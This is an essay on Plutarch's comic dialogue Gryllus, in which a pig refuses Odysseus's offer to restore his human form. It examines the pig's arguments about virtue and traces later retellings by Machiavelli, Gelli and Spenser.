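# Plutarch's Gryllus: the pig who refuses to become human again

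## Homer's Circe and the offer Odysseus makes in Plutarch's dialogue

*Gryllus* is a short comic dialogue by Plutarch, a Greek essayist and biographer from Boeotia, in central Greece, who lived from about 46 to about 120 CE. It belongs to the *Moralia*, the large collection of his essays and dialogues on ethics, religion, politics and other subjects. In the dialogue, Odysseus, the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*, asks the sorceress Circe to turn her animals back into human beings. One of them, a pig who was once a Greek man, refuses and argues that animals live better than people do.

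The comedy rests on a philosophical problem. The pig has a transformed preference, meaning a preference someone holds only after a change to their mind, body or way of life. Odysseus thinks the change discredits the preference. But Odysseus has only ever been a man, and his attachment to human life also has a cause. To settle the dispute fairly, one of them would need an outside standpoint from which he could assess his own values without relying on them. It is not obvious that either can reach one.

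### The text and its title

The dialogue's Greek title, *Peri tou ta aloga logō chrēsthai*, means roughly "On the fact that unreasoning creatures employ reason". Its Latin title is *Bruta animalia ratione uti*, and English readers often know it as "Beasts Are Rational". It is also called *Gryllus*, after the pig. Plutarch may have chosen none of these titles. Angelo Casanova notes in *The Time Setting of the Dialogue Bruta Animalia Ratione Uti* (2005) that *Gryllus* can hardly be original, and that scholars also regard the long title as a mistake. One scholar thought the long title would better suit another of Plutarch's works on animals.

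Whoever chose the long title was making a pun that much of the dialogue's humour also depends on. The Greek word *logos* means both speech and reason. Greeks commonly called animals *aloga*, creatures without *logos*, so the title means that creatures without *logos* use it. David Konstan explains in *A Pig Convicts Itself of Unreason* that the two meanings were closely linked in Greek thought, where the human power of speech was a sign that only humans could reason. A talking pig therefore looks like evidence for animal reason even before he makes an argument.

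Nobody knows when Plutarch wrote the dialogue. Harold Cherniss and William Helmbold, who translated Plutarch's *Bruta animalia ratione uti* (1957) for the Loeb Classical Library, liked to imagine that he was a clever young man when he wrote it, but conceded that the statistical study of his style does not support an early date. Some older scholars doubted that Plutarch was the author, and others argued over whether he had taken the material from Epicurean, Peripatetic or Cynic writers. The Loeb translators accept his authorship and think the only source anyone can name with confidence is Homer, read with a sense of humour. The surviving text ends abruptly on a joke and has several gaps, at least one of them probably long.

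### Circe in the *Odyssey*

In book 10 of Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919), Odysseus and his crew land on the island of Aeaea, and a party under his kinsman Eurylochus finds Circe's house in the forest. Wolves and lions bewitched by Circe fawn on the visitors like dogs. Everyone except Eurylochus goes inside. Circe serves them cheese, barley meal, honey and wine, mixed with a drug to make them forget their native land. Then she strikes them with her wand and pens them in sties. They have the heads, voices, bristles and shape of pigs, but their minds are unchanged (10.239–240). They weep as she throws them acorns.

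Odysseus escapes the same fate because the god Hermes gives him a protective herb. He threatens Circe with his sword, makes her swear not to harm him, sleeps with her, and then refuses to eat until she frees his companions. She rubs each pig with a second drug. Their bristles fall away, and the men stand up younger, taller and better-looking than before, and cling to Odysseus, sobbing. Nobody asks them beforehand whether they want to be men again, but their minds have not changed, so presumably their wishes have not either, and their weeping in the sty has already made those wishes plain.

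Homer says that the men Circe turned into pigs kept their human minds, but Plutarch's pig is content to be a pig and says so. Homer may already hint at this idea, because his Circe gives the men a drug to make them forget their homes, and he doesn't explain how they could forget while their minds stayed unchanged. Such a drug would surely alter what a man wanted, which is close to what Plutarch's Odysseus comes to suspect. Plutarch also lets his pig speak. Homer's pigs lose their human voices, so they could not have explained themselves to Odysseus even if he had asked.

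### A stranger, not a shipmate

Gryllus is almost certainly not one of Odysseus's own crew, though retellings often make him one. If Plutarch is following Homer's order of events, Odysseus has already rescued his men by the time of this conversation, and the animals still on the island are other people.

Many scholars place the dialogue in book 10 of the *Odyssey*, where Circe's main episode falls, but Casanova places it in book 12, during Odysseus's second visit. By then he has spent a year with Circe, sailed to the land of the dead and come back to bury a companion. In the Perseus text of book 12, Circe brings food to the shore, and the crew feast until sunset and fall asleep by the ship. She then takes Odysseus aside to talk and warns him about the Sirens, Scylla and the other dangers ahead. Her speech ends, dawn comes, and she walks home without a formal farewell. Casanova suggests that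 Plutarch noticed this gap and set his dialogue there.

His best evidence is the dialogue's first line, in which Odysseus tells Circe that he believes he has learned "these facts" and will not forget them. The line makes little sense at the start of book 10, but it fits as a reply to Circe's long speech in book 12, which she begins by telling Odysseus to listen and adding that a god will remind him of what she says. Both speakers open with the same two Greek words, *tauta men*. That echo alone would not prove much, since the words are ordinary and refer to different things in the two passages. But in the dialogue Odysseus is also already about to sail, a decision he reaches only at the end of book 10.

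Casanova's further argument, from Odysseus' fear of Circe, is less secure. Gryllus taunts Odysseus for trembling at Circe's side in case she turns him into a pig or a wolf. In book 10 the herb and the oath protected him, and he lived with her for a year without fear. On his return he stays on the beach and sends others to her house, which Casanova takes as a sign that he no longer trusts her. That may be right, but Homer mentions no such fear and has Odysseus sit down alone with her in the dark.

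There are good reasons to think Gryllus is a stranger to Odysseus, even if one rejects the book 12 setting. Plutarch's Odysseus asks whether Circe is holding any Greeks, which would be an odd way to ask about his own men. In the Loeb translation he speaks of restoring "comrades of mine", which may have encouraged the common mistake of counting Gryllus among them, but Circe's reply distinguishes his companions from "total strangers". Gryllus talks to Odysseus about "your companions" and "your king". He also remembers seeing Odysseus once in Crete, dressed for a festival in a purple cloak with a gold clasp, but a shipmate would have more to remember about him than that.

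Casanova's companion paper, *Il Grillo di Plutarco e Omero* (2005), shows that the details of the Crete story come almost word for word from book 19 of the *Odyssey*. There Odysseus, disguised as a Cretan, describes the same outfit to his wife Penelope and falsely claims to have met Odysseus in Crete. He does not tell this lie until years after leaving Circe, so the joke is that Gryllus claims to have witnessed a scene from a false story that nobody has told yet. Plutarch probably did not mean his readers to reconstruct a consistent biography.

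Some scholars have tried anyway. Gryllus draws several of his examples from Boeotian legend, and Boeotians had a reputation among other Greeks for stupidity, so the Loeb translators enjoy the picture of a Boeotian pig instructing the favourite of Athena, goddess of wisdom. Others have seen Plutarch himself in disguise. Casanova warns that such readings go well beyond anything Plutarch spelled out. When Odysseus asks who the pig used to be, Circe brushes the question aside and tells him to call the animal Gryllus, "grunter", if he likes. (It was also a real man's name, borne by the father and a son of the historian Xenophon.)

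### What Odysseus asks for

Odysseus says at once that he wants the men restored because it would bring him "noble glory among the Greeks" to rescue them from growing old in a piteous and shameful existence. He is moved partly by pity, but glory comes first. When he later explains himself to Gryllus, he mentions only the pity. This portrait is less flattering than Homer's. Casanova (2006), in *Il Grillo di Plutarco e la tradizione della figura di Ulisse*, traces it to the literature after Homer, especially Athenian theatre, where playwrights dwelt on Odysseus's ruthlessness.

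Circe replies that his ambition is about to ruin total strangers as well as himself and his friends. Odysseus answers that she is now mixing a potion out of words, and that he really would be a beast if he believed that becoming human again was a disaster. Circe says he has already worked a stranger magic on himself. He turned down an ageless and immortal life with her, and means to struggle through a thousand more dangers to reach a mortal wife who is no longer young, just to become more famous than he already is. She calls this chasing "an empty phantom instead of what is truly good".

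In Homer, a different goddess, Calypso, offers Odysseus immortality, and Casanova thinks Plutarch probably confused the two episodes from memory. Whether or not this was a mistake, the change helps the argument. Odysseus has assumed that only the animals were enchanted, but Circe describes his love of fame as an enchantment too, one that led him to refuse something better because he could not see its value. Although she is not a neutral witness, since she is the one he refused, Odysseus does not defend himself. He says that they have quarrelled about this often enough and asks her, as a favour, to let the men go.

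Circe will not turn the animals back into men on Odysseus's word alone. "You must ask them first if they are willing," she tells him. If they refuse, he must persuade them by argument alone, and if he loses, he must accept that he has judged badly about himself and his friends. These terms are Plutarch's most important departure from Homer, whose Circe frees the pigs because Odysseus demands it. They also mean that if the pig can show that a pig's life is better, Odysseus has been wrong about which life he should want for himself.

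Odysseus sees that asses, hogs and lions cannot hold a debate. Circe promises to make them able to understand and reply, then decides that one animal can answer for all of them. But as Konstan points out, a pig that can speak is no longer simply a pig. No one checks whether the other animals agree with their spokesman.

Circe then leaves, so that nobody can say Gryllus is arguing against his convictions to please her. This is a sensible precaution, but he still depends on her. In his first long speech he praises the abundance in which the animals live and refers to Circe as the lady who provides it. The drug may also have given him convictions that he would not otherwise have had, and her absence would not change them.

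### Two explanations and a reply

Odysseus tells Gryllus that he pities all the animals, especially the Greeks among them, and that any Greek who chooses may become a man again and sail home with him. Gryllus interrupts to say that Odysseus's reputation for intelligence must be a farce if he shrinks from a change for the better merely because he has not thought about it. He says Odysseus has run away from becoming an animal just as children dread medicine and run away from lessons, although both would improve them.

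The comparison is clever, but it can be turned against Gryllus. Adults do not usually let a child refuse medicine, so if Odysseus is right that the pigs are the ones who are ill, it would also justify restoring them against their will. Each speaker can cast the other as the child, so the comparison does not help decide which of them needs the medicine.

Odysseus suggests that the drug ruined the pig's mind along with his shape and filled him with perverse opinions, or else that he was always a swine at heart and some inclination of his own drew him into this body. The second suggestion depends partly on an editor's correction. The Loeb edition prints a word meaning "swinishness" where, as Konstan notes, the manuscripts have a word for habit or customary behaviour. Konstan thinks the manuscript reading would also imply that the man already had piglike desires. He adds that the idea was familiar,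 since people in ancient stories of metamorphosis often turn into the animal they already resembled.

Both explanations let Odysseus dismiss the refusal without considering the reasons for it. If the drug is to blame, the preference for being a pig comes more from the potion than from Gryllus himself, and restoring him might cure it. If he was always a swine, the preference is his own and the fault lies in his character. Restoring him would then put the same tastes in a less suitable body, and Odysseus would have to explain how this had helped him.

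Gryllus rejects both explanations. He addresses Odysseus as king of the Cephallenians, the people Odysseus rules in Homer, and offers to discuss the matter if Odysseus stops insulting him. The name may be a pun on the Greek word for head. Gryllus says the animals are right to prefer their present life "now that we have tried both", which anticipates John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century appeal to judges who know two ways of life. The argument has some force, because Gryllus remembers being a man and Odysseus has never been a pig. But it does not rule out the first explanation. If the drug altered Gryllus's judgement, he is using that altered judgement to compare the two lives, however clearly he remembers being human.

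Since neither side will accept the other's preference as proof, Gryllus proposes to argue from something they both value. He begins with virtue, or *aretē*, a Greek word for excellence of character or mind that is broader than the English term. The usual list had four virtues: courage, temperance (the proper control of desire), practical wisdom and justice, with piety sometimes added as a fifth. Gryllus observes that humans pride themselves on surpassing animals in all of these. He sets out to show that animals are better than people by the standards people use to praise themselves. If he had argued instead that pigs have more pleasure, Odysseus might have agreed without wanting to become one. Gryllus discusses courage first, then temperance, then practical wisdom. He also names justice at the start, but he never gets to it in the surviving text.

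## Gryllus's arguments that animals live better, and where they fail

Before he takes the virtues one at a time, Gryllus offers a general argument about souls. (References such as 987B are to the page divisions that editors print in the margins of the *Moralia*.)

### Admiring one country and loving another

The general argument begins with farmland (986F–987B). Gryllus once heard Odysseus tell Circe about the land of the Cyclopes, the one-eyed giants of *Odyssey* book 9, where crops grow without ploughing or sowing. Ithaca, Odysseus's own island, is rough goat pasture that gives a farmer very little for a great deal of work. Gryllus asks which land he rates higher, and warns him not to give a patriotic answer that he doesn't believe. Odysseus replies that he loves his native soil more, but that the other wins his "approval and admiration". Gryllus then reasons as follows:

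1. Land that bears crops without labour is better than land that bears them only after toil.
2. Souls are like land in this respect, so a soul that produces virtue untaught is better than one that needs teaching.
3. The souls of animals produce virtue without command or instruction.
4. Therefore animals' souls are better fitted for virtue than human souls.

Odysseus agrees about the land and about souls, and Gryllus says he has therefore conceded the point about animals too. He hasn't, because nobody has yet shown that animals have any virtue. Odysseus immediately asks what virtue a beast ever had, and the rest of the dialogue is Gryllus's answer.

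Konstan thinks Plutarch's first readers would have seen a deeper flaw. In Greek ethics, people deserve praise for their virtues precisely because they had to cultivate them. Wheat is the same however hard the farmer worked for it, so the field that needs less work is better. But if virtue consists partly in having trained oneself, the untaught soul produces something different. The example is also ill-chosen, because the best-known resident of that fertile country is Polyphemus, who ate several of Odysseus's men and whom Gryllus himself later uses as an example of stupidity.

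Gryllus remarks with some relish that Odysseus, the wisest of men, commends one thing while he "loves and prefers another". He doesn't pursue the point, though it affects the whole dispute. Odysseus can admit that another country is better and still, without being confused, prefer to live in Ithaca because it is his home. In the same way, he could lose every argument about virtue and still wish to remain a man. Circe doesn't allow for this, since she has told him that losing would prove his judgement poor. But the distinction is also a problem for Gryllus. If a man can love a place more than it deserves, so can a pig, so Gryllus needs his arguments about virtue, and not just his fondness for the sty, to show that life there is good.

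### Courage and the tamed cubs

Gryllus takes courage first (987C–988E), and his argument comes to this:

1. Real courage comes from a creature's own spirit. Fighting by trickery, under legal compulsion or from fear of something worse does not count.
2. Animals fight openly, without conscription or penalties for desertion, and never beg for mercy.
3. Men fight because law and public opinion force them to, or because they are more afraid of the alternative.
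4. Therefore animals have real courage and men do not.

Gryllus's best illustration is the first man aboard a ship, who takes the light oar because he dreads the heavy one. Nobody calls him brave for it. A man who faces the enemy to avoid torture or execution is making the same sort of choice, so Gryllus concludes that human courage is only "the cowardice of prudence". He adds that if courage came naturally to human beings, women would have as much of it as men, just as lionesses have as much as lions. Yet Penelope, a Spartan by birth, sits by the fire while strangers threaten her house. He also says that poets call warriors lion-hearted but have never called a lion man-hearted. Finally, he argues that animals feel pure anger, whereas men dilute theirs with calculation, as they dilute wine with water, so it fails them in danger.

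Konstan replies with Aristotle's view that courage means choosing to stand firm because it is noble to do so. By this standard, a hungry donkey that keeps grazing while its owner beats it is not brave, and a man who feared neither earthquakes nor waves would be mad. The calculation that Gryllus mocks is therefore part of courage. Courage also has to vary among people, since nobody would deserve credit for a quality that everyone had by nature.

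Gryllus could reject this definition, and Aristotle partly supports him by calling the courage that comes from passion the most natural kind, which needs only choice and purpose to become true courage. Konstan also grants that Greek had no separate word for what animals have. But Gryllus set out to win by the standards people use to praise themselves, and for the Greeks those standards included choice. The argument about the oars is stronger. A soldier who fights only because he fears the alternative is not acting for the sake of what is noble, so he fails Aristotle's own test. This is a good reason to doubt many human reputations for courage, but it doesn't show that a lion is brave.

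In the middle of this argument Gryllus makes an admission that weakens his case (987E–F). He says that full-grown animals will starve themselves to death in captivity rather than accept slavery, but that cubs and nestlings are more pliable. Their captors offer them "many beguiling allurements and enticements that act as drugs". These give the young animals a taste for unnatural pleasures and ways of living, and in time they lose the spirit to resist. A tame lion may be perfectly content, but Gryllus thinks its captors have corrupted it.

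So Gryllus cannot hold that every transformed preference deserves respect, and his account of the cubs closely fits his own case. He too has had a drug, lives on the good things his keeper provides, and does not want to leave. He could answer, consistently with how he talks about nature elsewhere, that a tame lion lives against its nature, while he lives in accordance with the pig's nature he has acquired. But that answer depends on judging him by the body Circe gave him. Odysseus can just as well judge him by the one he was born with, and Gryllus never explains why the later body should set the standard.

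### Temperance and the purple cloak

Odysseus raises no objection about courage. He says that Gryllus must once have been a very clever sophist, a professional teacher of argument, and asks him to go on to temperance. Gryllus supposes that Odysseus wants to hear praise of Penelope's chastity and of his own self-control in refusing Circe, though in Homer he does not refuse her. Gryllus says that a crow that loses its mate stays single for nine human generations, so Penelope is nine times less chaste than any crow.

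He then offers something more orderly (989B–F). Temperance, on his definition, cuts away desires that are extraneous and keeps the essential ones within due time and measure. He sorts desires by a scheme that belongs to Epicurus, the Athenian philosopher who taught that pleasure is the goal of life:

- The desire for food and drink is natural and necessary.
- The desire for sex is natural but unnecessary, since people can do without it.
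- The desires for things like gold, perfume and fine clothes are neither, and come from false beliefs about what is worth having.

Gryllus says that desires that are neither natural nor necessary pour into human beings from outside and overwhelm their other desires, like a foreign mob overpowering the citizens of a town. He claims that animals' souls are closed to such desires, and that animals satisfy their natural desires simply, mating in spring and eating the food proper to their kind. He concludes that animals are more temperate than people.

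Some of Gryllus's factual claims are wrong. He says that humans are the only omnivores, but pigs are omnivores too. He also says that animals never mate with their own sex, but soon afterwards mentions that people burn alive any cock that mounts another.

Gryllus's most persuasive evidence comes from his own life. As a man he was dazzled by gold, silver and ivory, and thought that whoever owned the most must be a favourite of the gods. He had plenty of everything else but took no pleasure in it, and complained that fortune had cheated him. When he saw Odysseus in Crete, he followed him about, envying the soft wool of his purple cloak rather than his intellect or virtue. Now Gryllus walks past gold as he would any stone, and when he is full he likes nothing better than to lie down in deep, soft mud.

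Gryllus regards losing his craving for gold as a cure. He says the craving made him miserable even when he had enough, which is a good reason to think he was better off without it. An opponent could say that he has merely lost the ability to enjoy gold, as a man who goes deaf stops caring for music, so his indifference now doesn't show that gold is worthless. But that doesn't undermine his account of how miserable he was before. His misery still wasn't a good reason to become a pig, because he could have stopped wanting the cloak and remained a man, as an Epicurean would have advised. The story also shows how empty his own human life was, so it is weak evidence about the lives of people who admired Odysseus for something other than his clothes.

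Konstan finds a contradiction in the definition of temperance. If temperance removes extraneous desires, a creature that never has any does not need it. He suspects that the Greek noun obscures this problem. The Loeb translates it as "curtailment", but it ordinarily means smallness or fewness, so Gryllus moves from reducing one's desires to simply having few. The objection is strong against this half of the definition, but the other half concerns keeping necessary desires in order, and animals do have necessary desires. An animal that eats until it is full and mates in season may be ordering its desires or just having them, which raises the question about choice again.

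Scholars disagree about how Epicurean Gryllus is. Phillip Sidney Horky (2017), in *The Spectrum of Animal Rationality in Plutarch*, treats him as an Epicurean throughout, and notes that Gryllus's earlier comparison with children who dread medicine has a famous parallel in the Epicurean poet Lucretius. Epicureanism would suit a pig, since the Roman poet Horace had called himself a pig "from the sty of Epicurus". But Horky concedes that Gryllus never says pleasure is the goal of life. Casanova writes in *La giustizia nel Grillo e la conclusione del dialogo* that scholars now generally think Plutarch drew mainly on the Cynics, who admired animals for living simply, and that the Epicurean element is smaller than older critics supposed.

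### Practical wisdom without a teacher

The start of the argument about practical wisdom (991D–992D) is lost in a gap in the text. Where the text resumes, Gryllus is saying that animals have no use for pointless arts and need no lessons in the necessary ones. He says that sick pigs go to the river to catch crabs, tortoises eat marjoram after eating a snake, and Cretan goats with arrows in them look for dittany, a herb that makes the arrowheads drop out. Nobody taught them to do this, and if Odysseus says that nature did, Gryllus replies that he is crediting them with the wisest teacher there is. If Odysseus would rather not call their ability reason, Gryllus says, he should find a more honourable name for it.

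The Stoics, the philosophers who most firmly denied that animals reason, knew many such cases and drew the opposite conclusion. Konstan cites the Stoic Hierocles, who observed that a lion watches a bull's horns but a wild ass's hooves, and attributed this to perception alone. Gary Steiner explains in *Plutarch on the Question of Justice for Animals* (2010) that the Stoics took a spider's perfect first web as evidence that the spider had no skill of its own and that nature was working through it. Unlearned abilities are compatible with either view, so Gryllus needs a different kind of evidence.

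Gryllus gives examples of animals learning and teaching. Horses and steers learn to dance and hold difficult poses in the theatre, and they remember their routines. Partridges train their chicks to hide by lying on their backs with a clod of earth held over them. Nightingales teach their young to sing, and nestlings reared by people sing worse because they miss these lessons. These examples are better evidence that animals think, but they undermine his argument about the soil, in which he praised animals for needing no teaching. Konstan suggests that Gryllus may regard such lessons as merely preliminary, but that is hard to believe when nightingales sing worse without them.

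The performing animals cause another difficulty, because Gryllus began by praising animals for refusing to submit and ends by praising them for learning tricks, contrary to their nature, from human masters. Lucas Herchenroeder (2008), in *Plutarch's Gryllus and the So-Called Grylloi*, reads the dialogue as a parody of elite learning and sees this reversal as its main joke. He adds that Gryllus himself looks domesticated, rather like Circe's captives in Homer. Konstan enjoys the point but thinks it less central. Gryllus has not strictly contradicted himself, since captivity could break an animal's spirit and still reveal its intelligence, but it follows from his own account that some of his cleverest animals have lost their courage.

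Gryllus's last argument for animal reason is that some animals are more intelligent than others (992C–D). No tree is more lifeless than another, he says, because no tree has a soul. Yet a sheep is duller than a fox, so both must have some of what the fox has more of. This seems to show that animals have some mental capacity that varies from species to species. But eyesight also varies between species without being a form of reason, so Odysseus could still deny that this capacity is reason.

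Konstan's broadest objection is that Gryllus's eloquence is no evidence about pigs, because a pig who can speak is no longer simply a pig. In ancient stories of metamorphosis, Konstan argues, a person either becomes an animal outright or keeps a fully human mind in an animal's body, as Io does in Ovid when she becomes a cow and scratches her name in the ground. He has found no ancient character who mixes the two, like the creature in the 1941 film *The Wolf Man*. Since Gryllus can give reasons and follow them, he is a man in a pig's body.

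If Gryllus had no reason until Circe let him speak, it is unclear how, while living as a pig, he could have compared that life with his old one. This weakens his testimony about the life of a pig, but it does not refute his claims about goats and dittany, which would be just as true or false if a human made them.

### How seriously Plutarch meant it

Plutarch also defends animal reason in *De sollertia animalium* (trans. 1957), or *On the Cleverness of Animals*, where a speaker called Autobulus argues for it in earnest. (Casanova takes him to be Plutarch's father, but Horky thinks he is Plutarch's son.) His friend Soclarus objects that animals do not aim at virtue, which is the purpose of reason. Autobulus answers that their imperfect virtue shows only that their reason is weak. He also uses the argument about the trees. But he says that "real and perfect reason is the product of care and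 education", which is nearly the reverse of the argument about the soil, and he admits that animals can be cowardly, unjust and stupid.

Stephen Newmyer, in *Plutarch on the Treatment of Animals* (1996), argues that Plutarch's settled view is that animals have reason and virtue in a lesser degree than humans, and that people may not mistreat them as if they had none. In a later book, which Konstan quotes, Newmyer finds the same doctrine in *Gryllus*, where an animal's nature includes a kind of innate rationality, and animals live closer to nature because they have less reasoning ability to misuse. Konstan agrees that Autobulus thinks something like this, but he doesn't count Gryllus's speeches as evidence for it, since he believes Plutarch is making fun of Gryllus. He also points out that Plutarch treats reason as a human possession in *On Brotherly Love* and *On Fortune*. A reviewer of Newmyer's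 translation, *Plutarch's Three Treatises on Animals* (2023), however, finds his case that Plutarch's view is consistent persuasive.

Horky offers a position between them. In *On Moral Virtue*, Plutarch divides reason by its objects. We use wisdom to contemplate things that simply exist, such as the earth and the stars. We use practical wisdom to deliberate about things that are good or bad for us, which involves dealing with chance. Horky describes this as a spectrum of rationality, with animals at the practical end, and concludes that much of what Gryllus says about animal intelligence agrees with Plutarch's own theory. A pig that finds the right food when it is ill would be using the humbler, practical kind of reason.

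If Newmyer or Horky is right, Gryllus wins a point that Konstan denies him, but he still hasn't shown that animals live better. Having a little reason does not make a creature's life better than the life of one with more. Newmyer's suggestion that animals, having less reason, have less of it to misuse comes closest to supporting the larger claim, but it would need an argument that people misuse theirs so badly that they would be better off with less. Plutarch probably meant some of Gryllus's complaints. The attack on people who eat meat for luxury, when the fields give them more than enough, resembles what Plutarch says in his own voice in *On the Eating of Flesh*. There is no similar sign that he thought a pig's life was better.

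### Sisyphus and the missing discussion of justice

Odysseus finally objects that it is violent to grant reason to creatures that "have no inherent knowledge of God" (992E). The text stops after Gryllus asks in reply whether they should then deny that so wise a man as Odysseus is the son of Sisyphus.

The insult relies on a scandalous tradition that his real father was the trickster Sisyphus, who had made Odysseus's mother pregnant before she married Laertes. In a surviving fragment of Greek drama, Sisyphus says that a clever man invented the gods to frighten people out of committing crimes in secret. The eighteenth-century scholar Johann Jakob Reiske explained that if anyone without knowledge of god lacks reason, then the atheist Sisyphus lacked reason and could hardly have fathered the clever Odysseus.

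This reply only half succeeds. Sisyphus denied the gods, but he understood the idea of them well enough to explain why someone would invent it, and Odysseus could say that animals don't have even the idea. Plutarch's word for knowledge here is *noēsis*, which Platonists used for the highest kind of thought and which appears nowhere else in the dialogue. Horky strengthens the objection by reading Odysseus as granting animals practical reason but denying them this higher kind, and Gryllus as answering with an insult.

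Many scholars think the rest of the dialogue is lost, because Gryllus named justice at the start and a Greek debate about the virtues could hardly leave it out. Konrat Ziegler supposed that Gryllus went on to prove that animals are pious and that Odysseus declared himself persuaded. Konstan also believes that a conclusion is lost. Casanova disagrees. He points out that Odysseus cuts the argument short by bringing in the gods, and infers that Plutarch wanted to stop before his joke turned into a treatise on justice among animals and towards them. He adds that Odysseus would be more likely to sail off in a temper after such an insult than to concede. In his view, Plutarch, like Plato, left his pupils or readers to work out the answer to the pig.

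Casanova is surely right that Ziegler's happy ending is hard to imagine. His argument from the interruption is weaker, because Odysseus also interrupts to ask about temperance, and the dialogue then continues for several pages. The text has so many other gaps that the loss of a final page would not be surprising. Gryllus would also have had trouble arguing that animals are just. In his speech on temperance, he praises the lion for letting the deer feed in its natural pasture, but doesn't mention that the lion then kills the deer.

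## How Machiavelli, Gelli, Spenser and La Fontaine changed the story

Plutarch's Circe will restore only animals who consent, and the one animal Odysseus asks refuses. Four later writers kept a refusal in the story but differed on how much it should count. In Spenser's version, the animals are turned back into men before anyone asks them.

### Machiavelli's pig

Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine political writer, was writing a satirical poem called *L'asino* (*The Ass*) in 1517, but abandoned it after eight chapters. Its narrator, lost in a dark wood much like Dante's, meets a servant of Circe who herds her mistress's animals. She hides him among them, gives him supper, takes him to bed and tells him that he too must soon go about the world in an animal's skin. Then she shows him a hall of more than two thousand animals and points out a fat pig lying in the mud. She says the pig would no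 more want to become a man again than a fish would want to leave the water. She tells the narrator to ask him, because otherwise nobody would believe it.

The question matters little, since the servant already knows the answer. But she promises to free the pig if he wishes, and the narrator makes the offer very courteously, hoping that God will give the pig a better lot if he would like one and keep him as he is if he is content.

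The pig refuses outright. He says the narrator is making a mistake that the pig once made himself, because self-love prevents people from believing in any good outside human life. He then argues that animals surpass people in prudence, fortitude and temperance. Much of this repeats Gryllus's case, but some of the examples are new. The pig says that animals migrate to find better air, whereas people move to unhealthy places to make money, and that animals are brave without hoping for a Roman triumph.

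After the virtues, Machiavelli's pig turns to what nature gives each creature. Other animals are born clothed, he says, but a human being arrives naked and crying. Nature gave people hands and speech, but also ambition and avarice, which cancel the benefit. Plutarch's pig claimed that animals have a share in *logos*, while Machiavelli's is content to leave speech to human beings because he thinks it isn't worth the vices that come with it. He adds that pigs do not hurt pigs, but men kill, crucify and rob one another. This is about as close as either pig comes to the missing discussion of justice. He ends by saying that he lives more happily in his mud than any man, and the poem breaks off before the narrator can reply.

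Earlier chapters give some reasons to doubt the pig. The servant explains that Circe's animals resemble the people they used to be: magnanimous people became lions and violent ones became bears. This supports Odysseus's suspicion that the pig was always a swine at heart. But the pig remembers holding the narrator's opinion for a long time, so something must have changed his mind. The servant also says that Circe feeds on the sighs of her herd, so the pig's contentment may not be typical.

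A story in Machiavelli's first chapter also bears on restoration. A Florentine boy cannot stop running through the streets. A quack treats him, and for more than a month he walks about soberly with his brothers, until he sees the long, straight Via Larga, drops his cloak and runs off. He keeps running for the rest of his life. Machiavelli concludes that the mind cannot resist its own habits or nature. He tells the story to explain why he has gone back to insulting people in verse, but the pig might have been just as hard to cure as the boy. Machiavelli never turns the pig back into a man, though Spenser later does this to a similar pig.

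### Gelli's ten refusals and one acceptance

Giovan Battista Gelli was a Florentine artisan, probably a hosier, and a member of the city's literary academy. *La fortuna francese della Circe di Giovan Battista Gelli* (Urbani, 2014) describes the opening of Gelli's *La Circe* (1549). Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) wants to take the transformed Greeks home. Circe finds the idea bizarre and doubts that any of them wants this, but she does not want to disappoint him. She also will not change the animals against their will, so she gives them back speech and reason for the length of the conversation and leaves.

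In Gelli's ten dialogues, Ulysses questions eleven animals, none of them a pig. He meets an oyster and a mole in the first dialogue, then a snake, a hare, a goat, a doe, a lion, a horse, a dog, a calf and an elephant in one dialogue each. The animals tend to suit their former lives. The oyster was a fisherman, the mole a farmer and the snake a physician. Only the doe had been a woman. All of them refuse to become human again except the elephant, who was a philosopher named Aglafemo.

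Urbani finds nothing especially new in the reasons for the refusals. The animals complain of human misery and vice, and praise nature for giving them the knowledge they need without study. Karl Steel's essay *Oysterpomorphism* shows that they also argue from their own circumstances. The oyster remembers the dangers of the sea and the drudgery of selling fish in Athens. Now it has a house that doubles as its clothing, and food drifts in. It has also picked up some philosophy from listening to Athenians talk. Before shutting its shell, it argues that if the end is nobler than the means, the earth must be nobler than people, because the earth devours them all.

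The oyster is less safe than it claims. Before agreeing to talk, it asks Ulysses to watch for crabs, which might wedge a stone between its open shells and eat it. It has exchanged the dangers it faced as a fisherman for new ones, and is better off only if the new ones trouble it less.

The doe's case is different, because she complains of how men treat women. She says, for example, that men shut girls up in temples by persuading them that they are servants of the goddess Diana, a plain reference to convents. This is a strong reason for refusing to become a woman again in the society she left. It is a much weaker reason to reject human life in general, since men could treat women better. But Ulysses is offering to return her to that society, and she has to answer that offer.

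Since Circe has restored the animals' reason, Ulysses cannot easily say that they refuse because they are unable to think. He could still say that their transformation has altered their tastes. Each refusal is also more drastic than it looks, because the animals have their reason only temporarily, and one that declines to become human is using its reason to decide to give it up.

Ulysses has given up and is about to sail when he meets the elephant on the shore. Unlike the other animals, the elephant listens without answering every point with irony. He comes to agree that the human intellect is superior because it is free to choose, and that the human soul can rise as far as the mysteries of faith. In the French translation of 1550, he and Ulysses switch from the familiar *tu* to the polite *vous* as the elephant is persuaded. Once he is a man again, he sings a hymn to the Creator who made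 humanity the most perfect creature on earth. Despite this pious ending, the Church's censors put the book on the Spanish Index in 1559 and the Italian one in 1590.

The natural explanation for the elephant's acceptance is that only a philosopher can appreciate what the others are giving up. Steel suggests a satirical alternative, that only a philosopher, and a male one, would be foolish enough to abandon a happy animal life. Steel also notes that Gelli kept his trade even after he became well known among Florentine philosophers. The hymn makes it hard to believe that Gelli meant the ending purely as a joke, but the satirical reading draws attention to the human life each animal would resume. All eleven have lived as both humans and animals, so that experience cannot explain why they disagree. But the fisherman would return to storms and the market, while the philosopher would return to philosophy.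 The elephant's choice is therefore good evidence that a philosopher's life is worth resuming, but weak evidence about a fisherman's.

### Spenser restores Grill without asking

The second book of Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene* (1590), an English allegorical epic, is about temperance. In canto 12 the knight Guyon and his guide, a pilgrim called the Palmer, capture the enchantress Acrasia, whose name recalls the Greek word for lack of self-control, and Guyon wrecks her garden. As they leave, her animals rush at them, apparently to rescue her. The Palmer calms them and explains that they are her former lovers, whom she turned into animals that matched their minds. Guyon asks the Palmer to change them back, and he does so by striking them with his staff, without anyone asking the animals whether they want to be human again.

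They become handsome men, but some are ashamed and others are furious to see their mistress a prisoner. One of them, Grill, who has just been a hog, complains more than the rest and insults the Palmer for bringing him back to his natural form. Plutarch's pig argues for staying a pig, but Spenser does not quote Grill's complaint or give his reasons.

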